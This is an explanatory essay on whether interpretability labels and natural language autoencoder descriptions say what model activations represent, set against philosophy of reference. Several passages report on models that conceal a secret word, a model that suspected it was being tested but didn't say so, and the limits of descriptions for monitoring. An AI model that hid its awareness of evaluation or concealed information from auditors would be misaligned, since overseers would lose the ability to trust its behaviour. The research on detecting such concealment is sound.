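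These results wouldn't be conclusive, because a model might answer "H₂O" if W represents clear, drinkable liquids and water is the most common one. Researchers would have to rule this out with further experiments, just as they do with further texts. Interventions also can't distinguish between labels true of exactly the same things. "Texas" and "the state that contains Dallas" pick out the same state, and both lead us to expect "Sacramento" after the swap.

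The experiment also has limits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest substitute built for a small test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add a correction for the substitute's errors and hold the attention fixed, so that the outputs match exactly. The two systems can still reach the same output by different steps. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over the layers after that. They also usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, so a successful swap doesn't test each feature's label.

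Šekrst and Geld still treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for testing an explanation. The original model itself outputs "Sacramento", and if the substitute misdescribed the computation, the effects predicted from it would tend not to appear. They think this reduces the dependence on the substitute but does not remove it, because the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder. The method is also laborious, and Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

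### Is a feature necessary for its word?

Cho and colleagues worked on a much larger scale but asked a narrower question, about the effects of one-word features, whose labels are easy to check. Their collection had 3.9 million features of all kinds from six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters: GPT-2 Small, three of Google's Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of similar size. The autoencoders came from three families trained in different ways.

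For each one-word feature, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the model's activations and measured the change in the model's score for that word as the next token. They compared this with the effect of removing another feature of similar strength. In 178 of 208 layers, removing the one-word feature lowered the word's score significantly more than removing the other feature did. This result held in all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 31 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 3 1B, it held in only 9 of the 26 layers with one family of autoencoders, and in 18 of the 25 layers tested with another.

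The typical effect was small. Removing a feature for an ordinary noun changed the noun's score by more than 0.1 in only 13% of cases, compared with 58% for numbers. Removing a feature in a late layer changed the output directly, whereas removing one in an early layer mainly disrupted the layers between it and the output.

In the two Llama-based models, 96–98% of the words kept or nearly kept their rank among the candidates at that layer after the removal, so other features apparently carried much of the same information. In most of the Gemma comparisons, the figure was 62–71%. The Llama and Gemma models differ in many ways besides their autoencoders, but feature families also differed within the same Gemma models. For 627 matched pairs of features for the same words, one family's features had larger effects on later layers than the other's. Cho and colleagues conclude that researchers can't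 assume a feature's causal role carries over from one family to another.

For W, a similar result would confirm that the feature helps the model to write "water". That would rule out labels unconnected with the word, but it wouldn't show whether W represents the liquid or the word, since removing either kind of feature should make "water" less likely.

### Units that change with the autoencoder

A larger autoencoder might not have contained W, which we have so far treated as fixed. It might have had separate features for rivers, tap water and rain instead. Researchers call this feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues encountered it when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a general feature for saying "during" should be, and found none. Their features also became less general as the transcoder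 grew.

Larger autoencoders do more than divide the features of smaller ones more finely. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones and checked whether the smaller ones then rebuilt the activations more accurately. Some of the added features improved accuracy, so the smaller autoencoders had missed some information. Others duplicated information the smaller autoencoders already had, and some of these combined several existing features into one.

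Training can lead an autoencoder to combine features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network uses six features to represent three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn the same six, and two of them are active for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active for a blue square. Because training rewards having few active features, it favours the nine, although the network itself uses six.

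Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are compounds like this by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into components including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task, and they remain uncertain whether networks have a unique, complete set of indivisible units.

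The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on the random numbers used to start its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in those numbers. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

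Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting values. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Rebuilding the activations and predicting the next token depended mostly on the stable features, while the unstable ones more often had labels about word fragments or punctuation. The researchers also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Labels for those features could still get high detection scores, but hardly any of the features were stable, so checking stability reveals a failure that labelling scores miss.

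The unstable features weren't just noise, because together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. Two surveyors can likewise map the same field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features differ between runs in this way, though they don't claim that all do.

Two features can even point in nearly the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired such features from different runs on image models. Li removed each feature in a pair separately and counted a success if the two effects on the output differed by no more than half the size of the first effect. The success rates in three settings were 12%, 41% and 70%. Li could not determine whether the successful pairs would get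 the same name in both runs, because the images' object labels named too few features.

The main reply to this evidence is that small autoencoders may be finding part of a real list of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of a few directions from one long list, a sum that autoencoders approximate. They also assume that the directions differ enough for the weights to be recovered from the sum. Peng and colleagues prove that if texts combine the features in sufficiently varied ways, the list is unique in a strong sense. No other list can rebuild the activations exactly with fewer features per text, and any shorter list needs at least twice as many features for some texts.

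They also prove that, under further conditions, a small autoencoder approximately recovers the most common features on the list and a larger one adds rarer ones. Surprisingly, this implies that if a general feature disappears through splitting as autoencoders grow, it should return once they are large enough to hold both the general feature and the specific ones.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers instead of generating more text. In autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger size, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Some general features did disappear and return.

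These results count against the view that autoencoder features are mostly artefacts of the settings. They don't yet establish the theory, because about 30% of the smaller autoencoders' features had no such match, and the uniqueness theorem assumes that the network is built from a list of this kind. Like labels, the theory also can't distinguish features that always occur together.

### Must the features have names?

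Even a unique list of features might contain many that no short English phrase describes. According to the strong feature hypothesis, however, a network's whole computation runs on directions in its activation space, each standing for one simple thing that people can name. There is a great deal of evidence for the weaker claim that some directions are like this, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the Texas experiment, but several arguments suggest that the strong claim is too broad.

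One problem is that there is no agreed list of simple concepts. "River" looks like one, but we could also treat it as a compound of "stream", "estuary" and "canal", or as a special case of "body of water". We have no obvious way to tell which of these a network ought to have as a unit.

A network may also need units that mean nothing outside its own computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the count isn't a property of the program's input or output. A researcher who looks only at the texts that activate such a unit may never find a good label for it. A unit might even mark plural nouns in one part of the computation and do something narrower elsewhere.

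A network can behave as if it knows something that none of its units represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. For example, a chess program might always move its knights correctly because many small mechanisms each exclude some illegal moves, although no part of the program represents the rule for knights. A complete catalogue of labelled features would then omit the rule.

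Defenders of nameable features can reply that networks and people are under similar pressures. Peng and colleagues compare the list of features to a vocabulary. Someone who always saw a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for the pair, but would need separate words once they saw a tree on its own. Peng and colleagues suggest that this pressure helps explain why essentially all human languages have words for things like rivers and the colour red. If it also shapes networks, we should have words for many of their features.

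In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason to expect a network's representations to match the world. They assume that hidden variables, such as whether a scene contains an elephant, generate the data. Under certain conditions, a network that learns its task perfectly will represent those variables linearly, so its representation of an elephant and a ball together is the sum of its representations of each. If few variables are present at a time, methods like sparse autoencoders can then recover them individually, though in an arbitrary order.

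If the argument applies to real networks, there is a fact about which variable a feature corresponds to. But it requires demanding conditions: the hidden variables must be recoverable from the data, all of them must matter for the task, and training must find the best possible solution. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such variables is controversial, and compare it to believing in an ideal Platonic reality. The mathematics also doesn't name the variables, so if "water" and "clear drinkable liquid" are both candidates for one of them, we still have to find out which it is.

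These replies make it plausible that many features have good labels, which is enough for much practical work. But they don't show that every feature has one. Someone would have to establish that before certifying a model as safe by reading a complete list of labels.

### Too little evidence, or no fact?

Researchers may be unable to choose between two labels because their evidence is too limited to show what the feature represents, or because there is no fact about what it represents. More evidence won't help in the second case, but the scores can look the same in both.

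Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled a feature because their evidence was too thin. While studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, they concluded from example texts that the feature was for sums ending in 5. It was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Every such sum ends in 5, but so does 7 + 8, which can therefore tell the two labels apart. The researchers found the mistake by mapping each feature's activity across the whole range of problems they were studying, which was possible because addition is simple. They expect worse errors in labels for features involved in refusing requests, which nobody can test as completely.

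There may be no fact about which axes are the right ones in Gerasimov and colleagues' shared regions. If two runs describe the same region equally well and the network treats no direction in it as special, then neither run has found the right units. But this concerns only the vehicle. Activity in the region as a whole could still represent something definite, such as water, just as the surveyors' field has a definite shape whichever axes they use.

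W's content is harder to settle, because even complete evidence could leave rival labels open. Suppose researchers tested W on every passage anyone might write, carried out every possible intervention, and still found it active on 60% of passages about muddy rivers and 35% of those about gin, with equally mixed effects. One person could say that W represents water and sometimes activates by mistake on gin. Another could say that it represents clear, drinkable liquids and sometimes activates by mistake on muddy rivers, or that it represents a mixture for which English has no word. They would agree about everything W does but disagree about which of its activity counts as a mistake.

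As with the kitchen smoke alarm, a higher score can't settle which label is correct. A tie wouldn't show that there is no fact about which is correct either, because W's content might depend on something besides its present behaviour, such as what caused the model's training texts. In the Twin Earth case, only something of that kind could make one label correct rather than the other.

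## If an activation can be rebuilt from a description, does the description say what it means?

A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that a few short passages of English replace the long list of feature strengths. One copy of a language model turns an activation into text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must carry much of the information in it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues applied the method to three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers now commonly use the method to audit models before release.

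The feature label "water" applies to W wherever W is active, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes the whole activation at one token, where hundreds of features may be active. If W is one of them, the description might mention water along with the genre of the text and the words likely to come next.

### From activation to text and back

Let *h* be an activation from one layer of the model, scaled to length 1. The first copy, called the verbaliser, has a prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The researchers insert *h* at the point where the network would normally receive the numbers for a word, and the verbaliser writes a text *z*. The second copy, the reconstructor, stops at the layer that *h* came from. It sees only *z* and produces an estimate of the activation, AR(z). Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error:

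L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with *h* as the right answer. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it leads to a smaller error. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time would give an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. For example, if guessing h̄ gave an error of 0.5 and the trained pair's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

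Nothing in the loss requires *z* to be readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore added a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting from the style it learned in the warm start.

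### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it began the second line, already mentioned a rabbit.

To test whether this reflected a plan, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

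Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at the line break. With a large enough multiple, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The researchers report that the edit succeeded only about half the time and that some completions were odd. Replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a different layer. They also note that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so adding Δ might simply have made that word more likely.

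Another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this last problem. They told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, then asked for an odd number in the user message. The model almost always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. Odd answers became much more common, and adding a random direction had less effect. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number, but add that the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt.

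### Removing one claim at a time

Descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model split descriptions into claims and check each claim against the text. They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false one.

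The researchers are cautious about treating this as evidence that reconstruction favours truth. The trends are noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. All the claims concerned the input text, so the results may not extend to claims about the model's reasoning. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat with further training, when it should have fallen if reconstruction favoured truth.

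In other models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* when they retrained the method on three open models. The descriptions also became more useful for answering questions about the text. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, more than 75% of the assertions in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

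### Picking out a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect these results, because a sentence can identify a state without describing it truly. They imagine a description with two clauses, one saying that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The clause about "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the state. If so, deleting the clause about bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector. Researchers could tell these versions apart by intervening on the state, because each version would lead us to expect different behaviour.

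They read the claim-removal test in the same way. They think the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording comes to the right region of activation space, and that true claims matter more only because they tend to be the closest. The test can't show whether closeness or truth is responsible, since the two usually go together.

A better test would change a claim's truth while keeping its topic. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) did roughly this by replacing single claims with false ones in descriptions from a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. Reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. But reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend more on the gist of a description than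 on its details.

Šekrst and Geld connect their distinction to Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. Suppose, for simplicity, that a reconstructor recovers only this shared referent. The two descriptions then get the same score, but only "the state where Dallas is" hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld also compare a description to Kripke's stick, which fixes the reference of "one metre" without giving its meaning.

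The comparison with Kripke is helpful but imperfect. The stick has the length that it fixes, whereas a description can lead the reconstructor to the right activation while being false of it. Similarly, if a witness tells the police to look for the man in the stolen coat, they may find the right man even if he paid for the coat. Even if the description fixes reference perfectly, it only identifies the activation, which is the vehicle of representation, and leaves open what that activation represents.

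Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a short proof of a related point. Let σ be any one-to-one rewriting of texts, such as exchanging "water" and "gin" wherever they occur. Change the verbaliser so that it writes σ(z) instead of *z*, and change the reconstructor so that it undoes σ before reading. The rebuilt activation is then

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

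The reconstruction is the same as before, so every reconstruction score is the same too. But someone reading the descriptions in English would now think the ones about rivers were about gin. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the words mean what they seem to mean.

Something similar can happen in practice. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start on Qwen 2.5 7B. After full training, the FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal warm start. Claude judged only 0.7% of the resulting claims plausible given the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal version. Claude's false summaries still almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, and Zhang and Turner suggest that a few such true details may be enough to rebuild much of an activation.

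Reconstruction can also fail to reward a description that is true and informative. Lek and colleagues show that if μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest achievable error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that correctly says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west cancel, so μ is zero and the error stays at 2, the same as with no description.

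### Did the edited word have the right content?

In the rhyme experiment, changing a word in the description changed what the model wrote, which seems to count against Šekrst and Geld. They reply that "mouse" only selected a different region of activation space, and that a word that described the region wrongly would have had the same effect if the reconstructor had mapped it to the same region.

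Suppose the trained pair used a private code, with "Tuesday" where English has "rabbit" and "Friday" where English has "mouse". Changing "Tuesday" to "Friday" would produce the same Δ and the same rhymes about mice, so the change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that a word has the right content. But no English reader would have predicted mice from "Friday". In the real experiment, the researchers chose "mouse" for its ordinary meaning, and the result fitted that meaning. This is evidence that the pair uses the word much as English speakers do, which a reconstruction score can't provide. As Šekrst and Geld would point out, the evidence comes from an intervention on the model.

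The edit is weaker evidence that the original activation represented "rabbit". The reconstructor maps English to activations, so it can produce a direction for "mouse" whatever the original activation represented. Adding enough of that direction might stop the model from writing "rabbit" even if it had no plan to use that word. It would help to delete the rabbit from the description without substituting another animal, and see whether the model then chose a different rhyme.

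The experiment with rewards is more informative about content. Šekrst and Geld object that the edited state might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to produce certain outputs. The experiment does leave this open, but a belief that even numbers earn a reward and a record of an instruction to that effect are both about even numbers and reward. They differ more in their role than in what they represent.

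Rival contents are harder to rule out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to detect when Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on real evaluations than on ordinary use, and tended to mention it less after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld answer that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. An experiment would have to separate "this is a test" from "this prompt looks artificial", which are rivals in much the same way as "water" and "clear drinkable liquid".

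### In defence of the method

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking the resulting hypotheses by other means, and they never present a good reconstruction as proof that a description is true. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore looked for training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers, and found them. Šekrst and Geld accept this use of descriptions, but object that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden aims and deception, where auditors most need them.

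There is also evidence against a private code. Shuffling the points of a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. A code that depended on particular English words would probably stop working after translation. Denamganaï found that a reconstructor from a different model family could use the descriptions for Qwen about as well as the reconstructor trained with them. Dingeto found private codes in small artificial tests, but they don't seem to explain most of what the larger systems write.

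Training may also remove a clause that contributes nothing. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, then dropped it completely within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Descriptions have a maximum length, so useless words take up room that useful ones could fill. This result weakens the example of the idle clause about bad news, though training can still keep a false clause if its wording helps the reconstructor.

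The reconstructor's design gives defenders a stronger argument. It starts as a copy of the model's own early layers. If it still processed English as the model does, a good reconstruction would mean that processing the description puts the network into nearly the state being described, which would be a reason to think that the description and the state have similar content. But training changes the reconstructor, and the experiment with false summaries shows that it can learn to rebuild activations from descriptions that are almost entirely wrong. The argument would be more convincing with a reconstructor that had never been trained on the verbaliser's texts.

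The descriptions can also reveal things that are hard to learn by asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, or what a writer's native language was. It usually did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by describing the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model.

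These successes are mostly in identifying which topics or facts are present, and the method is worse at identifying what a state does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked an AI agent to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with access to the descriptions than it did by reading the conversation alone. The descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

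Denamganaï found a similar gap for facts about the conversation itself. A language model read descriptions of activations and tried to pick the true account of each conversation from a set in which the other accounts had one or two details altered. It achieved only 12% of the possible improvement over an uninformed score for Qwen, and about 25% for Google's Gemma. Identifying which conversation a description came from was much easier, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen across several ways of reading the evidence.

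### Which question does reconstruction answer?

Reconstruction answers one of the three questions that a label combines, namely which internal state the researcher means. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev tests this directly with an independent version of the method. Chalnev rebuilt activations from their descriptions and looked for the closest match among 1,000 candidates. The match was correct 95.7% of the time, which Chalnev says mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good.

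The meaning of the description's words depends on how English speakers use them, and the warm start and the penalty keep the verbaliser close to that usage. Establishing what the state represents requires other evidence. Bazzani and Mossing recently had to add a separate reward for claims that another model could verify against the text, because reconstruction alone did not provide one. With this reward, the descriptions became substantially more accurate.

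Even a perfect reconstruction would not show what W represents in the Twin Earth case. Suppose engineers on both planets train natural language autoencoders on their identical networks, using identical summaries and the same random choices. Whenever W is active, both verbalisers produce the same description containing the word "water", and both reconstructors rebuild the same activation. The scores are therefore equal whether W represents H₂O on one planet and XYZ on the other, or the same thing on both.

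## What is the triviality objection to reference by description?

The word "water" raises the same puzzle as W. On Earth it refers to H₂O and on Twin Earth to XYZ, although speakers on both planets would describe what they are talking about in the same words. Descriptivists can reply that the description still fixes the reference, but different liquids satisfy it on the two planets. Two-dimensional semantics makes this reply precise and extends it to almost every word. The triviality objection is that the extended reply would hold on any theory of reference, so it does not support descriptivism.

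### Two ways to consider Twin Earth

Suppose our planet turns out to be like Twin Earth, with XYZ in every river. Then "water" has referred to XYZ all along, and chemists have been wrong about its formula. Philosophers call this taking Twin Earth as actual. We can also take Twin Earth as counterfactual, which means accepting that our water is H₂O and asking what would have been true if the rivers had contained XYZ instead. They would then have contained no water, only something that looks and tastes like it.

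A matrix shows how the two ways of considering a world affect the sentence "water is H₂O". Each row is a world we treat as actual, and each column is a world at which we then evaluate the sentence.

| | Evaluated at Earth | Evaluated at Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Earth taken as actual | True | True |
| Twin Earth taken as actual | False | False |

In the top row "water" refers to H₂O, so the sentence identifies H₂O with itself, which is true everywhere. In the bottom row "water" refers to XYZ, which isn't H₂O anywhere.

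Let V(a, c) be the entry in row *a* and column *c*, and let @ be the world that really is actual. The sentence's two intensions are then

secondary intension: S(c) = V(@, c)

primary intension: P(a) = V(a, a)

The secondary intension is the row for the actual world, and the primary intension is the diagonal from top left to bottom right. For us on Earth, the secondary intension of "water is H₂O" is true at both worlds, while its primary intension is true at Earth and false at Twin Earth. This distinction helps with Kripke's puzzle that if "water" and "H₂O" refer to the same stuff, it seems that water could not have been anything else, yet chemists had to discover what it was. What they discovered is the primary intension, while the necessity belongs to the secondary intension.

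The primary intension of "water" gives H₂O at Earth and XYZ at Twin Earth, while its secondary intension, for us, gives H₂O at both. The description "the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes" picks out H₂O at Earth and XYZ at Twin Earth whichever world we take as actual, so its two intensions are the same, and at these two worlds they match the primary intension of "water". A descriptivist can therefore propose that this description, or a more careful one, gives the primary intension of "water", and that the secondary intension holds that reference fixed across worlds. "Water" and the description would then differ in meaning, as Kripke argued, but the description would still fix what "water" refers to.

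The philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson have developed this proposal most fully. Chalmers's "primary" and "secondary" intensions are Jackson's "A-intensions" and "C-intensions" (for "actual" and "counterfactual"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) points out that the framework doesn't guarantee that a speaker's judgements about the various worlds, which the matrix records, come from any stable criterion for what counts as water.

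### Semantic and metasemantic readings

In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker distinguishes two explanations of the pattern. On the semantic explanation, the primary intension is part of a word's meaning. In Bochner's (2013) summary, it is what a competent speaker grasps, and it determines the secondary intension given which world is actual.

The word "I" fits the semantic reading well. In English, "I" refers by rule to whoever is speaking, and "tomorrow" refers by a similar rule to the day after the utterance. If Stalnaker says "I am flying to Canberra tomorrow" on 18 February 2002, the sentence is true if Stalnaker flies there on 19 February. The rules explain why the utterance has that content. David Kaplan gave this account of words such as "I", "here" and "now", but treated names as having no such rule. Stalnaker interprets Chalmers and Jackson as extending Kaplan's account to names, words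 for natural kinds and most other descriptive words.

On the metasemantic reading, the matrix records what an utterance would have meant if the facts had been different. In one of Stalnaker's examples, a policeman tells a driver to wear glasses, and the driver replies, "I've got contacts." The driver means contact lenses, but the policeman thinks the driver is boasting of influential friends. The matrix has one row for worlds where the driver's words are about lenses and another for worlds where they are about friends. To fill in each row, we first have to know what the words mean in that world. The matrix therefore summarizes those meanings and can't be what gives the words their meaning.

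The two readings therefore explain a word's reference and its primary intension in opposite orders. On the semantic reading, a word refers to H₂O because it has a certain primary intension and H₂O is the liquid in our rivers. On the metasemantic reading, the word refers to H₂O because of how the people who use it are connected to H₂O, and it has its primary intension because similar connections would have given it other referents in other worlds.

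The two readings also differ over a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge that doesn't depend on evidence from experience. On the semantic reading, if a sentence is true all the way along its diagonal, anyone who understands it can in principle work out that it is true without investigating the world. Stalnaker shows that this doesn't follow on the metasemantic reading. Suppose someone sees "7 + 5 = 12" and isn't sure whether the writer is using ordinary numerals or counting in base 8, where "12" stands for ten. The sentence is false in the worlds where the writer is using base 8. Even a sentence of simple arithmetic therefore has a false entry on its diagonal, so we can't use the diagonal to determine what anyone knows a priori.

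### Writing the causes into the description

The causal theory of reference fits naturally with the metasemantic reading. On this reading, a name's meaning is just the person or thing it refers to, and the chain of uses leading back to that referent explains how the name got that meaning. Causal descriptivists instead make the chain part of the meaning, so that a name means something like "the individual at the other end of the chain that brought this name to me".

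David Lewis defended this position in a footnote, which Soames (2023) quotes in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*. Lewis said that Kripke had refuted only a version of descriptivism that relied on famous deeds and other distinctive facts. He thought a better version could use "the place I have heard of under the name 'Toromeo'", or "the causal source of this token", where a token is a single use of the name. He referred readers to the causal theorists' writings for an account of the causal relation.

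Causal descriptivism handles Kripke's cases easily. The man at the origin of our use of "Gödel" is Gödel, not Schmidt, however little we know about logic. If causal theorists amend their theory to cover "Madagascar", a name whose reference changed through a misunderstanding, causal descriptivists can add the same amendment to their description. No case that the causal theory gets right could count against a description with the same content.

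Jackson gave a general argument for expecting this. As Soames presents it, facts determine what a term refers to, so we must be able to state those facts in a theory. The theory has to match ordinary speakers' judgements about what the term refers to in various cases. A description drawn from the theory that speakers implicitly follow must therefore fix the reference correctly, so descriptivism can't fail. Soames finds this suspicious because it is in effect an a priori argument about what form an empirical theory must take.

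### The objection in steps

The triviality objection accepts much of Jackson's argument but denies that it helps descriptivism. We can set it out as follows.

1. Some facts determine what a term refers to.
2. We can always describe those facts. If a relation R connects the term to its referent, we can form the description "whatever stands in R to this term".
3. That description picks out the right thing in every world where people use the term. If we list what it picks out in each of those worlds, we have a primary intension for the term.
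4. This works for any R. Every term that refers therefore has a matching description and a primary intension, whichever theory of reference is true.
5. So the existence of the description and the primary intension doesn't show that the description fixes the reference, or that anyone knows anything about the reference a priori.

The same reasoning would imply, absurdly, that descriptions give people their eye colour. Genes largely determine eye colour, so "the colour that this person's genes produce" correctly describes nearly everyone's eye colour, and there is a function from sets of genes to colours. But nobody could have worked out that function without studying genetics.

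Block and Stalnaker pressed the point about a priori knowledge in their 1999 paper *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*. Chalmers and Jackson held that we can't explain consciousness in physical terms if we can't deduce facts about conscious experience a priori from a complete physical description of the world. Block and Stalnaker replied that we can explain water physically even though we can't deduce the facts about water in this way. Since "water" has no satisfactory definition in microphysical terms, their opponents might appeal to its primary intension. According to Chalmers and Jackson's *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), Block and Stalnaker argued against this move in the tenth section of their paper, on the grounds that the two-dimensional framework is a good way to represent a priori connections where they exist but doesn't show that there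 are any.

Chalmers and Jackson agree, and say their own case never depended on the framework alone. Both sides therefore accept that merely having a primary intension proves little about a priori knowledge. Stalnaker's later discussion is closer to the more general charge that any theory of reference yields a matching description. He observes that every theory of speech and thought, causal or not, must include an account of which facts give sounds and marks their meanings. He describes the framework as first of all a way to represent how meanings depend on those facts.

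Someone could object to the second step by doubting that every language has the words to describe R. That wouldn't help descriptivists much, since speakers are unlikely to associate a word with a description that nobody can state. The first step is more open to doubt, because if the facts don't settle whether a term refers to one thing or another, there may be no single referent for the description to match.

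### What would count as fixing?

The objection leaves open that descriptions sometimes fix reference. Gareth Evans introduced the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip, without knowing who that was. Stalnaker agrees that the description fixes the name's reference in this case. Evans could use the name to talk about its bearer only as the inventor of the zip, whoever that might be. But "Julius" is a special case, and Stalnaker disagrees with Chalmers and Jackson about whether it is a good model for words in general.

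According to Soames, a description fixes a term's reference only if the term refers to something *because* that thing satisfies the description. It isn't enough that the referent happens to satisfy it. "Julius" meets this condition, since the name would have referred to someone else if Evans had chosen "the inventor of the tin opener" instead.

The causal description of "Gödel" seems to fail. If a lecturer convinced every speaker that the causal theory of names is false, the speakers would presumably still use "Gödel" to refer to Gödel. Causal descriptivists can reply that the description is implicit in how speakers use the name, and that a lecture wouldn't change that. But then they need evidence for the implicit description. Showing that the name's reference follows the causal chain isn't enough, because the causal theory predicts that too.

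Jackson offers a better kind of evidence. Causal theorists arrived at their theory largely by thinking about imaginary cases such as Gödel and Schmidt. When readers agree that "Gödel" refers to Gödel in that story, they seem to be using something they already knew about the name. Jackson argues that if speakers can say what a term refers to in any case described to them, they must have a description in mind, although it may be too complicated for them to state.

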